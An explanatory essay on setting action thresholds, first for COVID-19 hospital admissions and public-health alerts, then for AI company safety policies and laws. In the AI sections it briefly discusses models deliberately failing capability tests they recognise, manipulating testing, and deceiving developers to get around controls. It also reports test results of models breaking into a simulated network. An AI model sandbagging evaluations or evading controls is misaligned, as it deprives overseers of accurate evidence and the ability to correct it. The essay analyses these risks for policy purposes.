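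Both teams used daily hospital admissions for COVID-19 as a signpost. Counts of confirmed cases rose and fell with the supply of tests. Deaths came about three weeks after infection, and hospitals reported them later still. The number of occupied beds depended on how long patients stayed as well as how many arrived.

*Correlations and Timeliness of COVID-19 Surveillance Data Sources and Indicators* (Scobie, Panaggio and colleagues, 2023) later measured the time lags between these signals in the United States. From April 2022 to March 2023, emergency department visits and the share of tests that were positive moved four days before hospital admissions, and case rates moved one day before. The share of intensive-care beds in use moved four days after admissions, and state-reported death counts moved 21 days after.

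An early signal is useful only if it predicts the harm. Bilinski, Salomon and Hatfield (2023) note in *Adaptive metrics for an evolving pandemic* that officials stopped using the share of positive tests as a threshold for closing schools because it did not reliably predict transmission inside schools.

### How delay lowers the threshold

A lockdown takes time to relieve hospitals because people who are already infected keep falling ill and everyone else is slow to change their habits. The time between deciding on an action and when it takes effect is called its lead time. During a lockdown's lead time, the number of patients keeps growing.

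Suppose the number of patients doubles every d days and the action takes L days to work. The number then doubles L/d times before growth stops, so officials who act at T patients will end up with T × 2^(L/d). For that to equal the hospitals' capacity, they need

threshold = capacity × 2^(−L/d)

With 1,000 beds, a lead time of 14 days and a doubling time of 7 days, the number of patients doubles twice during the lead time, so the threshold is 1,000 / 4 = 250 patients. If the number doubles every 3.5 days, it doubles four times during the lead time, and the threshold is 1,000 / 16, or about 62. At that point 94% of the beds are still free, which makes it hard to persuade people that a lockdown is due.

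Officials who act at 250 patients because they expect a 7-day doubling time will face 4,000 patients if the true doubling time is 3.5 days. Waiting to confirm the trend is also unsafe. At this faster rate, if they reach 62 patients and wait for one more doubling, the peak will be 2,000, twice what the hospitals can hold.

The same formula can be turned into a countdown:

days until capacity = d × log₂(capacity / present number)

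Officials act when the time left before beds run out falls to the lead time, L. With 200 patients and 1,000 beds, they have 16 days left if cases double every 7 days, but only 8 if cases double every 3.5 days. If the lead time is 14 days, they can wait about two days in the first case but are already late in the second. This rule adjusts automatically when growth speeds up. Flood planners do a similar calculation over decades to find the date by which they must decide.

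A shorter lead time lets officials wait longer before acting. If a city cuts its lead time from 14 days to 7 by preparing orders and public messages in advance, its threshold at a 3.5-day doubling time rises from 62 patients to 250. An earlier signpost has the same effect. Admissions rise four days before intensive-care occupancy does, which is more than half the doubling time when numbers double weekly and more than all of it when they double every 3.5 days.

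Some delay comes from the way officials process the data. Austin used a seven-day average of admissions because daily figures are noisy and hospitals report less at weekends. But when admissions double every 7 days, the average of the past week is 24% below today's figure, a delay of almost three days. When they double every 3.5 days, the average is 40% below.

### How many false alarms to accept

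The delay formula gives a single number only if planners know the growth rate and the lead time. In practice they can at best estimate the probability of harm if they don't act, and they have to decide what probability is high enough to justify acting.

Let p be the chance that the harm is coming. A false alarm, in which officials act although no harm was coming, costs F. A miss, in which they fail to act and the harm arrives, costs M. The expected cost of acting is (1 − p) × F and the expected cost of waiting is p × M. Acting is cheaper when p × M is greater than (1 − p) × F, which rearranges to

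p > F / (F + M)

If a miss is 19 times as bad as a false alarm, officials should act once the chance of harm passes 5%. If they always act at exactly 5%, 19 out of 20 of their actions will be false alarms on average, and together those are as bad as the one miss they avoid.

M is the loss from missing the chance to act, which is usually much less than the harm itself. Bilinski and colleagues define it as the damage the action would have prevented, minus the cost of the action. If an outbreak would do damage of 100 and a lockdown costing 1 would prevent a fifth of it, M is 20 − 1 = 19. If the lockdown would prevent only a tenth, M falls to 9 and the cutoff rises from 5% to 10%. This is one way to account for the effect of false alarms. People who have sat through several needless lockdowns may ignore the next one, and officials need better evidence before using a less effective measure.

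Bilinski and colleagues write the rule as 1 / (1 + w), where w is M divided by F, and try three values of w. Their "don't cry wolf" setting treats a miss as half as bad as a false alarm and gives a cutoff of 67%. Treating the two errors as equally bad gives 50%, and their "better safe than sorry" setting, which treats a miss as twice as bad, gives 33%. They suggest different cutoffs for different measures. For example, they say officials might want a low risk of misses for business closures and accept more false alarms for handing out rapid tests. Under the rule, however, an expensive closure calls for a higher cutoff than handing out tests, unless the closure would prevent far more harm.

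The rule is useful under deep uncertainty because people only need to judge whether the probability is above the cutoff. If one adviser puts the chance of a hospital crisis at 10% and another at 40%, both can support acting at a cutoff of 5%. For the 1,000 beds, a 10% chance that patients are doubling every 3.5 days is enough to justify using the threshold of 62. But the rule does not help people who disagree about the costs. A restaurant owner and an intensive-care nurse may have different values of w, though if the cutoff is published they can at least see what they disagree about.

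### Who acts, and when they stop

A threshold has no effect unless someone has the authority to act when it is crossed. Austin's thresholds came from a task force that included the mayor, the city's health authority, the head of the county government and leaders of all the area's hospitals. The city published daily admissions on a public dashboard, with the thresholds marked, and explained in advance what would change at each stage. But Texas could overrule the city, as it had already done on 1 May 2020 by requiring Austin to relax its first stay-at-home order.

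Duque and colleagues wanted the thresholds to "guide rather than dictate policy". For instance, they thought leaders could reasonably delay a citywide lockdown if an outbreak in one nursing home pushed admissions over the threshold. But officials under pressure can find a special reason for delay in almost any wave. A city could limit this by listing the permitted exceptions beforehand and naming who must approve them.

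Standing down needs its own rule for two reasons. First, admissions fluctuate. If a city locks down when average admissions rise above 80 and reopens when they fall below 80, it could close and reopen several times in a week when the average moves between 78 and 82. Second, admissions may be falling only because of the restrictions. In the model of Yang and colleagues, an infected person in a population with no immunity would infect 1.02 others on average under the strictest stage and 1.45 under the next one down, so relaxing restrictions could restart growth at once.

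The first Austin design allowed a lockdown to end only when average admissions were below the threshold and COVID-19 patients filled less than 60% of the beds available for them. By the delay formula, reopening at 60% occupancy leaves room for about three-quarters of a doubling in patients before the beds are full. The second design used the same admissions threshold to tighten and to relax restrictions, but kept the city in each stage for at least two weeks. This minimum prevents rapid switching, but it also prevents officials from correcting a mistaken move during that time.

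### Austin's alert system

The delay formula assumes steady growth, but an epidemic speeds up when schools open and slows as people become immune. The Austin modellers therefore simulated the epidemic 300 times, with chance variation in how it spread, and used a computer to search for the thresholds that worked best across all the runs.

Duque and colleagues modeled a city that could be in one of two states. Lockdown cut transmission by 90% from its level before the pandemic, and the relaxed state cut it by 40%. They used a computer to search for the thresholds that gave the fewest days of lockdown while keeping the chance of exceeding hospital capacity at or below 1%. The resulting threshold for locking down was 80 admissions a day until the end of September 2020 and 215 after that. The later threshold could be higher because, in the model, enough people would have had the virus by then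 for the next wave to subside without a lockdown.

Under this policy, the city would spend about 135 days in lockdown by September 2021. An arbitrary threshold of 50 admissions would also protect the hospitals, but it would add more than 150 days of lockdown. The results depended heavily on how well the city could shield older and sicker residents. If shielding cut their risk by 80% instead of 95%, the best thresholds fell to 30 and 110, and both deaths and days in lockdown more than doubled. The model assumed that people would comply with a new order immediately, which would tend to make its thresholds too high.

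Yang and colleagues replaced the two states with four stages, coloured blue, yellow, orange and red, so that the city could slow the virus before it needed a full lockdown. They counted a day in each stage as ten times as burdensome as a day in the stage below, and required intensive care to stay within capacity in at least 95% of simulations. The resulting thresholds were 10 admissions a day for yellow, 20 for orange and 120 for red. They then tested these thresholds and other policies on 300 new simulations.

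| Policy | Threshold for red | Median days in red | Chance of exceeding intensive-care capacity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Austin, four stages | 120 admissions a day | 14 | 2.7% |
| Only yellow and red | 90 admissions a day | 65 | 1.7% |
| Four stages, protecting total beds | 200 admissions a day | 0 | 20% |
| France's thresholds | 60% of intensive-care beds | 39 | 38% |
| Harvard Global Health Institute's thresholds | 25 new daily cases per 100,000 people | 42 | 0% |

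France's thresholds led to almost three times as many days in red as Austin's and let intensive care overflow more often, in 38% of runs. The delay formula explains much of this. If restrictions take 14 days to work, a threshold at 60% of capacity is low enough only when the number of patients takes 19 days or more to double. By the time the red stage took effect, the wave was already large and took longer to bring down. Harvard's thresholds protected intensive care in every run but kept the city in red three times as long as Austin's.

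The comparison somewhat favours Austin. Yang and colleagues tuned their thresholds on the same model they used for the test, while France and Harvard had designed theirs for other places. Yang and colleagues also tested only the intensive-care part of the French system, which also required a high infection rate before it reached its top level. And they assumed that a day at each stage was ten times as bad as a day at the stage below. A city that thought a day in red was only twice as bad as a day in orange would have chosen different thresholds. But the weakness of a late signpost doesn't depend on these details.

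The system has guided the city since May 2020. Yang and colleagues checked its assumptions every week and found a reason to change the thresholds only once. In October 2020 the hospitals cut their estimate of intensive-care capacity from 331 beds to 200, because they had more patients with other illnesses and too few staff. The modellers recalculated and advised moving to orange and red sooner. City leaders feared that a sudden change would damage public trust, so they delayed the announcement until admissions began to rise.

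Austin moved to red on 23 December 2020. The number of patients in intensive care peaked on 12 January, just below the 200 beds available. If the city had kept its old threshold for red, it would have moved later or not at all, so the October revision probably mattered a good deal. By 22 March 2021, Austin's county had reported 73 COVID-19 deaths per 100,000 people, compared with 120 in Houston's county, 143 in Dallas's and 161 in Texas as a whole.

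These figures show that Austin followed its plan through a severe winter and that its hospitals coped, but not how much of this was due to the thresholds. The death rates aren't adjusted for differences in age, income or the number of people who could work from home. Residents may also have become more careful when they saw the news from the hospitals, whatever stage the city had declared. The peak could have come so close to the limit because the threshold was well chosen, or because it was poorly chosen and the city had some luck.

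### When thresholds go out of date

Austin's revision dealt with a change in the hospitals, but a threshold can also go wrong because the disease changes, as happened in the United States in 2022. That February, the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) began to rate every county's COVID-19 risk as low, medium or high, using ratings called Community Levels. In a county with fewer than 200 new cases per 100,000 people in a week, the level was high if there were at least 20 new hospital admissions per 100,000 or if COVID-19 patients filled at least 15% of hospital beds. In a county with 200 or more cases, the cutoffs fell to 10 admissions or 10% of beds. Where the level was high, CDC recommended measures such as masks in indoor public places. It also suggested that communities look at earlier signals, such as virus levels in wastewater.

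CDC chose these signposts because they were correlated with deaths and intensive-care use three weeks later, but it did not tie the thresholds to any particular death rate. Joshua Salomon and Alyssa Bilinski examined what death rate the thresholds implied in a 2022 paper in *Annals of Internal Medicine*. According to Xiang's *The CDC implements a community-level metrics program to inform COVID-19 policy*, they found that three weeks after an area's level became high, it averaged 2.6 deaths per 100,000 people a week. Nationwide, that rate would mean about 8,600 deaths a week. Lower thresholds would have caught more of the dangerous periods but raised more false alarms. Which is better depends on how bad a miss is compared with a false alarm, and CDC had not published a view on that.

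The levels also changed often. Mokhtar, Parpia and colleagues applied them to data from July 2020 to July 2022 in *Evaluation of the United States definitions for COVID-19 community risk levels* (2022) and found that about a quarter of counties changed level from one week to the next. Only 30% of counties at the medium level stayed there for the next three weeks. The CDC formula used the same thresholds for raising and lowering a county's level and, unlike Austin's system, set no minimum stay. Lowering the bed threshold from 10% to 5% raised the share of medium counties that kept their level to 45%. Some of the changes came from gaps in the hospital data, which Mokhtar and colleagues had to fill by simulation, but when they left those hospitals out, the medium level was still steady only 35% of the time.

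Bilinski and colleagues then asked how well any fixed threshold could have worked. They defined high mortality as more than one death per 100,000 people a week, a level based on the peak of a severe season for other respiratory viruses. For each state and week, they checked whether a threshold correctly predicted high mortality three weeks ahead, since a shorter warning would leave too little time to act. A threshold of five weekly admissions per 100,000 was the best of those they compared in three of the six quarters, when it was right more than 90% of the time. It was the worst in the second and third quarters of 2022, when it was right less than half the time.

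By then, most people had some immunity, and the omicron variant killed a smaller share of the people it put in hospital. Scobie and colleagues found that after April 2022 the same rate of admissions came with about half as much use of intensive-care beds as before. The old threshold therefore kept triggering alarms for waves that caused few deaths. In those months, assuming that each state's mortality would stay in the same category, high or low, three weeks later gave better predictions than any of the fixed thresholds.

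Bilinski and colleagues proposed keeping the harm fixed and letting the threshold change. Each week, their method uses the most recent weeks with known deaths to estimate how admissions were related to high mortality three weeks later. It then uses that relationship to convert current admissions into a probability of high mortality, and rates an area as high risk if the probability is above 1 / (1 + w). When admissions are the only signpost, this means setting a new admissions threshold every week.

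On the held-out test data from the first nine months of 2022, the updated thresholds were right 77% to 83% of the time for states. Fixed thresholds that had done almost as well on the 2021 data were right only 45% to 68% of the time. The best updated version beat the Community Levels by 12 percentage points for states and 6 for counties. It needed only hospital admissions and the area's current mortality, and a version updated quarterly did only slightly worse.

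Updating has a drawback that these scores leave out. People agree on a threshold in advance so that nobody can move it when it becomes inconvenient, and critics of pandemic policy often complained that officials were "moving the goalposts". Bilinski and colleagues answer that the process must be transparent. A government could publish the death rate it wants to avoid, its value of w and the formula for updating, and give officials no say over the resulting number. Austin had a good reason for its revision in October 2020, but residents had no published rule to check it against.

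The method also updates late, because it has to wait for deaths. In simulations with very sharp waves, it did worse than a fixed threshold. Bilinski and colleagues compare it to a fire alarm, because it signals a surge that has already begun, and advise governments not to wait for it if an unusually lethal variant appears abroad. It also needs a steady record of past harms, which planners lack for rare catastrophes and AI companies lack when they set thresholds on dangerous capabilities.

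CDC took a simpler course in May 2023, when the national emergency ended and much of the reporting stopped. It replaced the Community Levels with ratings based on hospital admissions alone, keeping the thresholds of 10 and 20 per 100,000. Scobie and colleagues found that the new ratings would have matched the old ones more than 99% of the time across 3,220 counties, so the change made the system easier to run but did not bring it up to date.

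### The World Health Organization's alert levels

Numerical thresholds suit a known disease in a place with good data. The World Health Organization (WHO) has to warn of diseases nobody has seen before, and it uses judgement to decide when to do so. Under the International Health Regulations, a binding agreement among 196 states, its director-general can declare a "public health emergency of international concern" after consulting a committee of experts.

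WHO declared such an emergency over COVID-19 on 30 January 2020, but many governments took strong measures only in March. The regulations did not define a pandemic at the time. Think Global Health, an online health policy publication, describes both WHO and its member states as slow to respond. In 2024, governments agreed to add a higher level, the "pandemic emergency", which came into force on 19 September 2025 (WHO, *Amended International Health Regulations enter into force*, 2025).

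MIA's *WHO updates global health rules to strengthen pandemic preparedness* (2025), a news agency report, lists the spread of a disease across borders and a threat to the capacity of health systems among the conditions for the new level. A high risk of these is enough, so the director-general can declare it before hospitals are full. In principle, that deals with lead time. But no number defines when a risk is high, and a government that dislikes the decision can dispute it.

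The link between the alarm and any action is weaker still. A declaration encourages countries to protect themselves, but it doesn't oblige them to close schools or restrict gatherings. The United States formally rejected the amendments and is not bound by them. South Centre (2025), an intergovernmental organisation of developing countries, reports that a few other countries also rejected them, mainly on grounds of national sovereignty. It calls the rejection misguided.

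A second level could even slow some responses if governments treat the lower one as a sign that they can still wait. In Austin, each stage had its own measures, so reaching orange required immediate action. A health ministry could likewise decide now what it will do on the day WHO declares each of its two levels, such as releasing stockpiled masks at the lower level and starting at-risk investment in vaccine factories at the higher one.

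## Thresholds in AI company policies and laws

AI companies and lawmakers have also set thresholds, mostly using three measures: the computing power used to train a model, the model's abilities in tests, and the harm it has already done. No AI system has yet caused a catastrophe, so nobody can check which measure would have changed first.

### Compute, capability and harm

Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations that a developer's chips perform while training a model. For language models, engineers usually estimate it as

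training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

where parameters are the numbers that training adjusts and tokens are the fragments of text that the model learns from. A model with 100 billion parameters and 17 trillion tokens needs 6 × 10¹¹ × 1.7 × 10¹³, or about 10²⁵ operations. The developer chooses both numbers before training starts, so a threshold on compute gives an early warning and needs no test of the finished model. Three laws use one.

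| Law | Training compute, operations | Revenue test | Deadline for reporting incidents |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | More than 10²⁵ | None | "Without undue delay" |
| California's SB 53 | More than 10²⁶ | Over $500 million a year for the main duties | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger |
| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | More than 10²⁶ | Over $500 million a year | 72 hours |

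Under the EU law, regulators presume that a model above the compute threshold poses "systemic risk". Its developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of learning that the model will cross the threshold, and must then test the model, reduce its risks and report serious incidents. California and New York require large developers to publish and follow a safety framework, which sets out which capabilities call for which safeguards. None of the three laws requires a developer to stop when a model crosses the compute threshold.

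Compute is only a rough proxy for danger, partly because developers keep learning to do more with less of it. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), the company's safety framework, gives an example of normal progress in which compute triples and algorithms become three times as efficient. If algorithms improved that much every year, a model trained with just under 10²⁶ operations two years from now would be as capable as one that needs 9 × 10²⁶ today, but would still fall below the American thresholds. To keep catching models of the same ability, lawmakers would have to cut the thresholds by two-thirds every year. The European Commission can change its threshold without a new law and can also designate models that fall below it.

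A rough proxy is good enough when the action it triggers is a small burden. Writing a risk assessment is a small burden for a company with $500 million in revenue, so by the rule for false alarms a small chance of harm is enough to justify asking for one, even if many of the models above the threshold are harmless. Halting a training run is a much larger burden and requires better evidence of danger.

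Capability tests provide more direct evidence, but they come later and people can dispute the results. The American laws largely let companies choose their capability thresholds, which they must set out in their frameworks. OpenAI's leaders have suggested basing limits on perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text and falls somewhere between compute and capability.

Actual harm is the clearest signpost, but it comes latest. California's SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or do more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. If a government waited for such an incident before acting, there would be no dispute that the threshold had been crossed, but the government would have failed to prevent the first disaster. Smaller harms and near misses are more useful signposts. The law's reporting rules cover some cases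 in which nobody is hurt, such as when a model, outside testing, deceives its developer to get around controls in a way that shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe.

### An if-then commitment from 2024

A capability threshold needs an action attached to it. An if-then commitment is a promise that if an AI model shows a specified capability, specified safeguards must be in place. Holden Karnofsky, who helped develop the idea in 2023, explained it in a 2024 primer for the Carnegie Endowment, an American foreign policy think tank. His main example was advice on chemical and biological weapons. He thought the best models at the time probably could not yet give such advice well enough to matter.

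The threshold in the example is the ability to advise a malicious person well enough to give them a substantial chance of producing and releasing a catastrophic weapon. A developer may offer a model with that ability only in ways that reliably prevent a determined user from getting such advice. The developer must also store the model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, so securely that terrorists would be highly unlikely to obtain them. Anyone with the weights may be able to remove the model's training to refuse dangerous requests, so neither safeguard is enough by itself. A developer that cannot provide both should not deploy or even store the model. In practice, such a developer would probably have to pause development as its models approach the threshold.

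Karnofsky argued that people with very different forecasts could agree to such a commitment. Someone who expects the capability next year would expect strong safeguards soon, while someone who thinks it will never arrive would expect to pay for little more than testing. The commitment suits deep uncertainty because the parties need to agree only on what to do if a situation arises, not on how likely it is.

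Companies still have to find out whether a model has reached a threshold. An ideal experiment would give novices a laboratory and an AI model, ask them to make a weapon, and compare their success with that of a group without the model, but nobody could run it safely. Researchers can use a harmless substitute for the weapon, but such trials are slow and expensive. Most tests in 2024, such as sets of biology questions, were therefore much easier than the real task. A model that failed the questions would be unlikely to replace an expert adviser. Karnofsky also suggested a buffer, so that safeguards would be required once tests showed that a model was near the threshold, not clearly past it.

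### What a test result is worth

Passing an easy test doesn't confirm that a model is dangerous, though failing it can rule the danger out. Suppose a company thinks there is a 20% chance that its new model could give dangerous weapons advice, and gives it a quiz that any dangerous model would pass. If only 10% of harmless models pass the quiz, a pass raises the chance of danger to 0.2 / (0.2 + 0.8 × 0.1) = 71%. Once models know enough that 90% of harmless ones pass, a pass raises it only to 0.2 / (0.2 + 0.8 × 0.9) = 22%.

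In a post on its policy, Anthropic (2026) described a "zone of ambiguity" in which its models passed most of the quick biology tests. The company could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but the test results were not strong evidence that the risk was high either. It supported a large laboratory trial to settle the question, but the results were still ambiguous, and such trials take so long that more powerful models are available by the time they finish.

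An ambiguous result can still justify acting. If the company's cutoff is a 5% chance of danger, a 22% chance is more than enough, and Anthropic did introduce safeguards as a precaution in such cases. It had hoped that crossing a threshold would prompt governments and rival companies to act, but it could not persuade them, because a company that is unsure whether its own model is dangerous has a weak case for asking others to act.

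If models can recognise tests, even a failed test may not be reassuring. Only 10% of harmless models pass the early version of the quiz. Suppose that a dangerous model has a 30% chance of recognising this quiz and deliberately failing it. The chance that a model which fails is dangerous is then (0.2 × 0.3) / (0.2 × 0.3 + 0.8 × 0.9), or about 8%, compared with zero if dangerous models never did this. At a cutoff of 5%, the company would now need safeguards whether the model passed or failed, so the quiz would no longer affect the decision.

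Hospital thresholds don't have this problem, because a virus does not spread differently when someone is counting admissions. Anthropic acknowledges the problem in version 3.4 of its policy, where it declines to guarantee safety from a technology that may increasingly be able to "detect and manipulate testing". Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, lists as a limitation of its assessment that models may notice tests more often than the company believes. Developers can respond by limiting what a model can reach and by monitoring its ordinary work, where it has less reason to think it is being tested. Those measures take more resources than a test, and they have to be in place before anyone has shown that the model is dangerous.

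### Anthropic's policy before 2026

Anthropic published the first safety framework of this kind, its Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. It defined AI Safety Levels (ASLs), based on the levels that laboratories use for dangerous germs, and required the safeguards of a higher level for more capable models. Anthropic specified ASL-2 and ASL-3 in detail and left the higher levels mostly undefined, expecting to fill them in once it knew more. Eleven other companies have since adopted similar frameworks.

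In October 2024, Anthropic reviewed the first year of its policy on the policy's web page and reported several lapses. It had finished one round of tests three days late, and some tests had left out basic techniques for getting a model's best performance. The original policy had called for a safety buffer, so that tests would give warning before a model's effective compute grew sixfold. Anthropic conceded that it could not confidently predict that far ahead with its methods. The company thought these lapses posed minimal risk. It extended the interval between tests from three months to six to avoid rushed work.

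In May 2025 Anthropic introduced ASL-3 safeguards, including classifiers, which are separate AI models that screen users' requests and the model's answers for weapons content. Anthropic says the policy led it to develop better classifiers, and sooner, than it otherwise would have. But that month it also narrowed the ASL-3 security standard. Previously, the only insiders outside the standard's scope were highly sophisticated ones working for a state. The revision put all sophisticated insiders outside it. Anthropic called the change minor, but the timing shows how easily a company can change a required action just as it falls due.

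### What version 3.0 changed

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) was a public commitment "not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" without adequate safeguards. Most readers took this as a promise to pause if necessary. The February 2026 rewrite, *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), no longer contained this commitment.

Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, compared the old and new versions for GovAI, a research institute that studies AI governance. They found that Anthropic had:

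- dropped the implied pause, the ladder of safety levels above ASL-3, and a threshold for models that could do the work of an entry-level AI researcher;
- turned its most demanding safeguards, such as security against theft by states, into recommendations for the whole industry;
- kept the ASL-3 protections already in place, the officer responsible for the policy and the channel for staff to report violations;
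- added a risk report every three to six months, a public roadmap of safety goals that do not bind the company, and a promise to try to match a rival's safeguards if they are more effective and cost about the same.

The main reason Anthropic gave was that if one company paused while its rivals carried on, those with the weakest protections would set the pace and the company that paused would lose its ability to do safety research. Some safeguards may also be beyond any single company. Anthropic cited a RAND report that called security against the most capable state hackers "currently not possible" and likely to require government help. Anthropic could have defined its higher safety levels loosely enough to comply, but it thought that would defeat their purpose.

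Another reason was that the old policy gave Anthropic an incentive not to declare that a model had crossed a high threshold, since doing so would have brought enormous costs or a pause. Its own employees also decided how to interpret ambiguous tests. Weaker consequences make it easier to report a crossing honestly. Karnofsky, who had explained the pause in the 2024 primer, led the work on version 3.0.

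Critics replied that a promise to pause was valuable because breaking it would have been embarrassing. A company that deployed a model without the promised safeguards would have faced scrutiny and perhaps regulation, but one that publishes a report admitting high risk and then carries on may attract little notice. Some also felt misled, because Anthropic had not corrected people who thought the commitment was unconditional. Since version 2, a footnote had allowed the company to lower its safeguards if a rival was about to cross a threshold without equivalent ones.

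Williams and Freund were rather negative at first but became more positive. They had never thought Anthropic was likely to pause, and they preferred an honest statement of what it would do to a promise it would not keep. They valued the risk reports, which also cover models the company uses internally. But they worried that other companies would copy the weaker commitments without the new reporting, and they noted that Anthropic still sets its own goals, judges its own progress and decides what to redact. They also thought that a company that blames a collective action problem should push harder for regulation. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has since moved in that direction. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) rejects a general pause but outlines a law with compulsory testing and limits on the pace of development.

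An early outside review supported the worry about self-assessment. Anthropic argued in a risk report that its models of February 2026 posed very little risk through automated research. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, concluded in its *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* that the company's report did not adequately support this claim.

The revision improved the reporting around Anthropic's thresholds but weakened the actions attached to them. For its highest thresholds, the company now promises mainly research, monitoring and disclosure. That may well be all a single company can credibly promise. If so, stronger actions have to come from governments or agreements between companies.

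Anthropic revised the policy four more times between April and July 2026. It clarified that it could still pause whenever it saw fit, allowed its Long-Term Benefit Trust, which oversees the company's public mission, to request outside reviews, and rewrote its threshold for new kinds of chemical and biological weapons. Version 3.4 took effect on 8 July, and Anthropic still listed it as current on 2 December.

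### A threshold met on a forecast

Under version 3.4 of its policy, Anthropic meets the threshold for automated research if its models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost. It also meets the threshold if it observes or expects progress in AI capabilities at twice the rate that would occur without significant help from AI, and automation is plausibly responsible for much of the doubling.

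The rate of progress is different from researchers' productivity. In Anthropic's example, a normal year brings a ninefold gain in effective compute, which combines growth in computing power with gains in efficiency. A year at double the rate brings two years' worth of gains, or 9 × 9 = 81-fold.

Anthropic wrote in August 2026 that the speed-up was less than a factor of two. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published in November, concluded that the models Anthropic had on 15 July might plausibly have crossed that threshold already. METR had seen a private version of the report and, according to *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026), used its figures to calculate a factor of 1.97. In Anthropic's example, a factor of 1.97 would mean a 76-fold gain in a year, compared with 81-fold for a factor of two, and nobody can measure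 AI progress precisely enough to be sure of that difference. Most of the METR and Anthropic researchers involved still leaned towards thinking that the company had not crossed the threshold by July. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) concluded from the same public evidence that it had.

On 10 November, Anthropic said in a prospectus for selling shares to the public that it had determined it had met the threshold. It based this on what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress, not on what it had observed in current models. Eight days earlier, it had admitted that it had in the past failed to notice a significant acceleration until afterwards. The word "expect" in the policy is therefore valuable, because it lets the company act on a forecast. Benchmarks measure finished models, so by the time they show faster progress, the research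 behind it is already over. A forecast gives the company some lead time, much as Austin would have gained time by acting on predicted admissions.

A forecast is harder for outsiders to check, however. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, saying it could help other developers go faster. According to Zinner, the redactions included the company's forecasts for future models. Bilinski and colleagues wanted officials to publish the formula when they update a threshold, whereas here the public has the result without the numbers behind it.

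The prospectus may have encouraged Anthropic to be frank. A company that misleads investors about a known risk can face lawsuits, so Anthropic had a legal reason, separate from its own policy, to declare the threshold met.

The actions that followed from the policy were modest. Anthropic plans ambitious security research, systematic tests of its models' behaviour, and complete records of its critical development work, which AI will search for signs of trouble. It must also get an outside review of any heavily redacted risk report on models that cross the threshold. Security against theft by states remains a recommendation to the industry. Then, on 30 November, Amodei announced that the company had paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security measures could keep up (Eadicicco, 2026, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*).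 Anthropic had not listed a pause among its plans for the threshold and chose this one at the time. The pause therefore shows that the company is willing to slow down, but not that its threshold would make it do so.

### OpenAI's "Critical" rating

Computer security provides a clearer example of models crossing a threshold. OpenAI has given two models, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra, a cyber capability rating of "Critical", the highest level of dangerous capability in its safety framework. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) tested both on a simulated company network that it had built to be hard to break into, with no deliberately planted way in. AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026), published on 1 December, also covers an earlier OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol.

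Both Astra models compromised the network without human help in every run they completed, and AISI concluded that the results supported the Critical rating. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its attempts, while GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded. GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest attempt took 5 hours 18 minutes and about $50 of computing, according to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026).

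The test was easier than a real attack in some respects. No security staff were watching the network, and a setup error gave the models more access at the start than AISI had intended. AISI had also switched off the models' cyber safeguards, so the results do not show what an ordinary user could do. They are a better guide to what someone could do after stealing the weights or getting around the safeguards. In Karnofsky's example, the developer has to guard against both dangers once a model crosses the threshold.

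Under earlier versions of OpenAI's framework, the rating could halt a model's development. In the original, OpenAI scored each model after taking its safeguards into account, and could continue to develop only those that scored "high" or below. The April 2025 revision required safeguards during development for a Critical model, and a halt to further development until the company had specified adequate ones. Despite the rating, OpenAI offers GPT-6.2 Astra to the public, with cyber safeguards switched on. Whether that is adequate depends on how well the safeguards and the company's security hold up, which AISI's results with safeguards off do not show.

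Britain's National Cyber Security Centre responded to the threshold crossing by telling organisations to reassess their resilience now (Constantin, 2026, *GPT-6.2 Astra 'blew through' the UK's hardest cyber test in five hours*). Defenders need lead time to repair their systems, so a public test result can be useful even if the developer changes nothing.

Organisations would have gained several months if they had agreed to start strengthening their systems when a model first beat AISI's smaller, weakly defended network, which an Anthropic model did in April 2026. Waiting for partial success on the hardest network would have given no warning, because models went from never succeeding to always succeeding with no stage in between. In version 3.4, Anthropic similarly suggests that earlier or more easily measured thresholds, with milder safeguards, might be sensible for automated research.

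### Crossing a threshold without consequences

When a model crosses a threshold and nothing bad happens, people can argue afterwards that the threshold was too low. They are sometimes right. METR agreed with Anthropic that the models of July 2026 posed a low risk of catastrophe, even though it thought they might have crossed the threshold for automated research. But safety thresholds are meant to be crossed before models become dangerous, so many crossings should look harmless. Under the earlier rule, a company that acts whenever the chance of disaster reaches 5% should expect no disaster after 19 in 20 crossings. If it raises the threshold after each of those, the threshold may be too high to prompt action before a disaster.

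In *Anthropic Risk Report*, a commentary on the August report, Zvi Mowshowitz predicts that a leading company whose model crossed a threshold in a seemingly harmless way would change the threshold or find some other way to ignore it. Mowshowitz also expects companies to act on an obviously dangerous model even if it technically falls short of a threshold. In a company that behaved like this, managers' judgement would govern decisions, rather than the thresholds. Mowshowitz would prefer companies to honour thresholds even when a crossing seems not to count.

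Anthropic's threshold for entry-level research work is a worrying case. On 10 February 2026, the company wrote that its newest model, Claude Opus 4.6, had not crossed the threshold, but that confidently ruling this out was getting harder and required more subjective judgement than it would like. Version 3.0 of its policy, released two weeks later, removed the threshold and the commitment to present a full safety case when a model crossed it. Anthropic did publish a report on the risk of sabotage by Opus 4.6, so it had not ignored the problem, and it may have been right that the old threshold was a poor one. But outsiders could not tell whether the company was correcting a bad threshold or avoiding an inconvenient result.

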